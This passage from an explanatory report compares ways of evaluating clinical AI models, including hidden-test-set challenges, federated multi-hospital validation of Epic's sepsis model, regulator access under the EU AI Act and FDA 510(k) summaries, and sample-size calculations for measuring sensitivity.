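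Leakage in Epic's data could not have inflated these outside results if the hospitals' patients were not in that data. But a hospital that gets a lower figure than the vendor can't tell whether leakage, old data or different patients caused the drop. Training the model locally also creates a risk of leakage, because the hospital might test the model on patients it was trained on. Mass General Brigham avoided this by testing on patients from a later year.

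### Developers submit code to a hidden test set

In the PhysioNet Challenges, the annual competitions described earlier, the developers' programs go to the data. The 2025 Challenge asked for programs that detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from ECGs. The 2026 Challenge uses overnight sleep recordings to identify people at risk of cognitive impairment, according to PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*. Each competition lasts eight or nine months:

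1. The organisers publish the training data and keep the validation and test sets, with their labels, to themselves.
2. In a trial phase of four to eight weeks, each team that wants to compete for a prize submits between one and five programs. The organisers use this phase to find errors in their own scoring.
3. In the official phase each team may submit up to ten more. The organisers run them on the hidden validation set and return a score.
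4. The final ranking depends on the hidden test set.
5. Each team writes a four-page paper on its method and defends it at a meeting.

Clifford says the limit on entries is meant to stop teams from probing the hidden data. Every score reveals a little about the hidden patients, so a team with unlimited attempts could keep whichever version happened to do best on them. In the earlier example of independent models that are each 85% accurate and tested on 1,000 patients, the best of 15 would score about two percentage points too high by luck, and the best of 1,000 nearly four. The final test set corrects for this, since a lucky version has no advantage on new patients. PhysioNet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for the 2025 Challenge* explains that only scored entries count toward the limit, so a program that crashes does not use up an attempt.

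The organisers also retrain each model from the team's code. On the Challenge's forum, 祁原涛 (2026), in *Code Issue*, asked whether a team could convert the large dataset into a faster format to save time. The organisers replied that they must be able to run a team's whole process, including the data processing. This rule is useful because errors often arise in data processing. The team behind the flawed lung cancer result had mixed test patients into its training data at that stage, a mistake it could not have made without access to those patients' data.

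If the organisers' labels for the hidden set are wrong, a program that makes the same mistakes will score well. Good labels are hard to get. The largest public set in the 2025 training data had only "weak" ones, according to PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*. Programs also go untested on any patient group missing from the hidden set. The organisers limit training time so that teams without powerful computers can compete, which rules out very large models.

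Commercial developers are unlikely to take part, since the 2026 rules ask for open-source programs and companies rarely hand over their training code. If the organisers dropped that requirement, they could still test finished products on a hidden test set, but they would lose the retraining check. Some collections could support this. Matsuo and colleagues note that MIDRC, an American collection of medical images begun during the pandemic, has a sequestered part as well as an open one.

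### Several hospitals run the system and share only the scores

Federated evaluation covers more groups of patients than a test at one hospital and, unlike a hidden test set, doesn't require anyone to gather records in one place. Each hospital receives the model, runs it on its own records, and shares only the scores.

The hospitals first agree on how to define a case and which patients to include. Each then installs and runs the same program and calculates its own results. To combine a measure such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags, the coordinator needs only the number of true cases and the number flagged at each hospital. If the system flags 45 of 60 cases at one hospital and 130 of 140 at another, the combined sensitivity is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. No patient records leave the hospitals, so a hospital in Munich could take part in a test run from Toronto without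 working out how to send its records abroad.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in nearly this way. Four American health systems analysed their own patients' data under a shared protocol and combined only the results, which covered 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis. All four were already running the software, so nobody had to send it to them.

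| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the old one at all four sites. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital cannot assume that another's threshold will suit it. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only large university hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis more often begins after admission.

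The last row qualifies the 60% figure. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alarm could have done little for patients who already had sepsis on arrival, but the hospital should know that the model does not cover them.

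Each health system had trained the model on its own records first, so this study did not test one fixed model. Wong and colleagues therefore could not measure how the model performs without local training, which is how a small hospital might end up using it. Doctors could also see the alarms during the test, but the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, so the alarms probably did not distort the labels much.

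Federated evaluation has other limits and privacy risks. The coordinator cannot reread a patient's notes to check whether a hospital labelled the case correctly. Very small counts can still identify someone, so the scores may need the same rounding as results from a secure platform. A model trained on clinical notes could also expose details of the patients in its training data to every hospital that receives it.

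### What a regulator can inspect

A regulator with access to the developer's data could look for the hidden faults directly. It could compare patient codes to see whether anyone was in both the training and the test set, ask doctors to check a sample of the labels, and count the patients in each age group. But if the data came from several hospitals, one person might have a different code in each, and the comparison would miss the overlap.

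As adopted in 2024, Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and test data of a high-risk AI system where they need it for their work. They can also demand the source code, but only if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

Authorities will have little occasion to use the power on medical devices for some time. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU rules. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the political agreement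 that led to the amendment, puts medical devices in the second group. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Even then, an authority that finds a fault may not publish the data behind it, so doctors would have to rely on the authority's judgment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA publishes a summary of each decision, but its reviewers see a fuller file. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell how much evidence the reviewers considered.

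The FDA's public summaries of AI devices contain little information. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Only 79 of the devices (11.4%) had test or validation data available online. More than half of the summaries did not give the size of the study, and the median among those that did was 300. Most (95.5%) did not describe who the patients were.

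Data were online for 28.4% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. But the later devices were less likely to have a published study, perhaps because researchers had had less time to write one.

Evidence that the devices help patients is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI device on the FDA's list by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial, and three of those trials had an outcome such as death or serious illness as their main measure. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed some, but there would have to be many times more trials with such outcomes for this evidence to be common.

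Published studies usually don't supply the missing information on patient groups either. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 reported both the number of patients in an age, sex or ethnic group and the product's results for that group.

Britain is moving towards checking medical devices throughout their use. A national commission concluded that regulators rely too much on a single assessment before a device goes on sale, and on 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations, according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. The MHRA opened a new round of a programme that tests ways to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them, and a timetable for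 the remaining changes is due by spring 2027. Such monitoring would catch a system that gets worse as patients or treatments change, which inspecting old training data cannot do.

### How many patients a test needs

A hospital may have the right to test a system and still have too few patients. Suppose it expects the system to catch 85% of sepsis cases and wants to measure this to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It can use Buderer's formula, as given in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*:

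cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / precision²

= 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs 196 / 0.05 = 3,920 patients to find 196 cases. The other 3,724 are more than enough to measure the false alarm rate to within about one percentage point, so missed cases are harder to measure.

The result agrees with *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which recommends at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. The hospital should also allow for the system performing worse than expected. If it catches only 60% of cases, the same precision requires 369 cases, or about 7,400 patients.

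The hospital needs many more patients if it wants to know whether the system works equally well for different groups, because each group needs its own 196 sepsis cases. The table assumes that 5% of each group has sepsis and that the groups are the same size.

| What the hospital wants to measure to within 5 points | Cases | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for all patients together | 196 | 3,920 |
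| Sensitivity for men and for women | 392 | 7,840 |
| Sensitivity for men and women in four age bands | 1,568 | 31,360 |
| Sensitivity for one group that makes up 10% of patients | 196 in that group | 39,200 |

Real hospitals are worse off than this, since sepsis is often rarer than 5%. Two critical access hospitals (small hospitals that mainly serve rural areas) in Mass General Brigham together had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in 11,215 encounters over five and a half months. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within about seven percentage points. They would need almost eleven months to reach 196 cases, and nearly nine years to reach 196 in a group that makes up a tenth of their patients, by which time Epic would surely have replaced the model.

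A small hospital can save some work by searching old records for known cases and measuring sensitivity on those, since this requires no healthy patients. But the hospital must be able to run the product on old records, and the search will leave out cases its doctors missed at the time, which are the ones an alarm is meant to catch.

Pooling the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study gives 198 Asian patients with sepsis among 227,091 encounters, just over the number needed. Michigan alone had 32, enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% only to within about 12 points. But the 198 patients' scores came from four differently trained models, so a combined figure would not describe the model at any one of the hospitals.

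The median FDA study, with 300 patients, looks small by this standard. If 5% of them had the condition, the study would have 15 cases and a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Many studies of imaging products deliberately include more patients with the disease. With 150 cases, the margin would fall to about six points, but the study would still provide almost no information about separate groups.

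### Who can block a test

The vendor has the most control because it owns the software. Epic shares full descriptions of its models only with customers, and a researcher at a hospital with a different record system cannot run them. A contract could also forbid the customer from publishing test results or letting outside researchers help. A hospital can best negotiate the right to test a product and report the results before it signs, when the vendor still wants the sale. A vendor can also decline to supply its program for a hidden test set or a federated test. Singh argued in 2021 for more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily and hospitals can switch off if they turn out to be useless.

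Data holders can also refuse to take part in a test. Each of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed approval from its own ethics board, and any of them could have withdrawn. A hospital that has paid for a system and told its staff to trust it may prefer not to publish a bad result. In the EU, the European Health Data Space should make it harder for data holders to refuse access to hospital records, starting in March 2029.

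Cost probably stops more tests than either. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly use sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. A silent test needs people who can extract the records, define the cases and analyse the results, and Mass General Brigham has its own digital health department. Developers have little reason to pay for the test instead. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a young company more for getting FDA clearance than for showing that its product helps patients, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not that benefit has been shown. Insurers that required a local test before paying would change this faster than a new law, but small hospitals would need help to run the tests.

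Confidentiality may also play a part. Ebad, Alhashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software as a Medical Device (AI-SaMD)*, reviewed 62 papers on AI medical software and found that 79% were reviews, surveys or theory. They suggest that hospitals do not want details of the systems they use to become public. This is a guess, and the high share may also be because a review costs much less than a trial.

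The table sets out which faults each kind of test can find when nobody blocks it.

| Method | Faults it can find | Faults it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital tests the product on its own patients | Poor accuracy at that hospital, too many false alarms, a badly chosen threshold, and poor results for any group with enough local cases | Whether leakage or wrong labels in the developer's data caused a poor result; failures in groups the hospital rarely treats |
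| Developers submit code to a hidden test set | Accuracy figures inflated by leakage or repeated attempts, and training code that does not reproduce the model | Errors in the hidden labels, failures in groups missing from the hidden set, and problems that arise only in daily use |
| Several hospitals run the system and share scores | Differences between hospitals, thresholds that do not transfer, and poor results for groups too small to test at one hospital | Labelling mistakes at a participating hospital, and the cause of a poor result |
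| A regulator inspects the data | Patients in both the training and test sets, wrong labels, and missing groups | Poor accuracy at a particular hospital, and a decline after the system goes into use |
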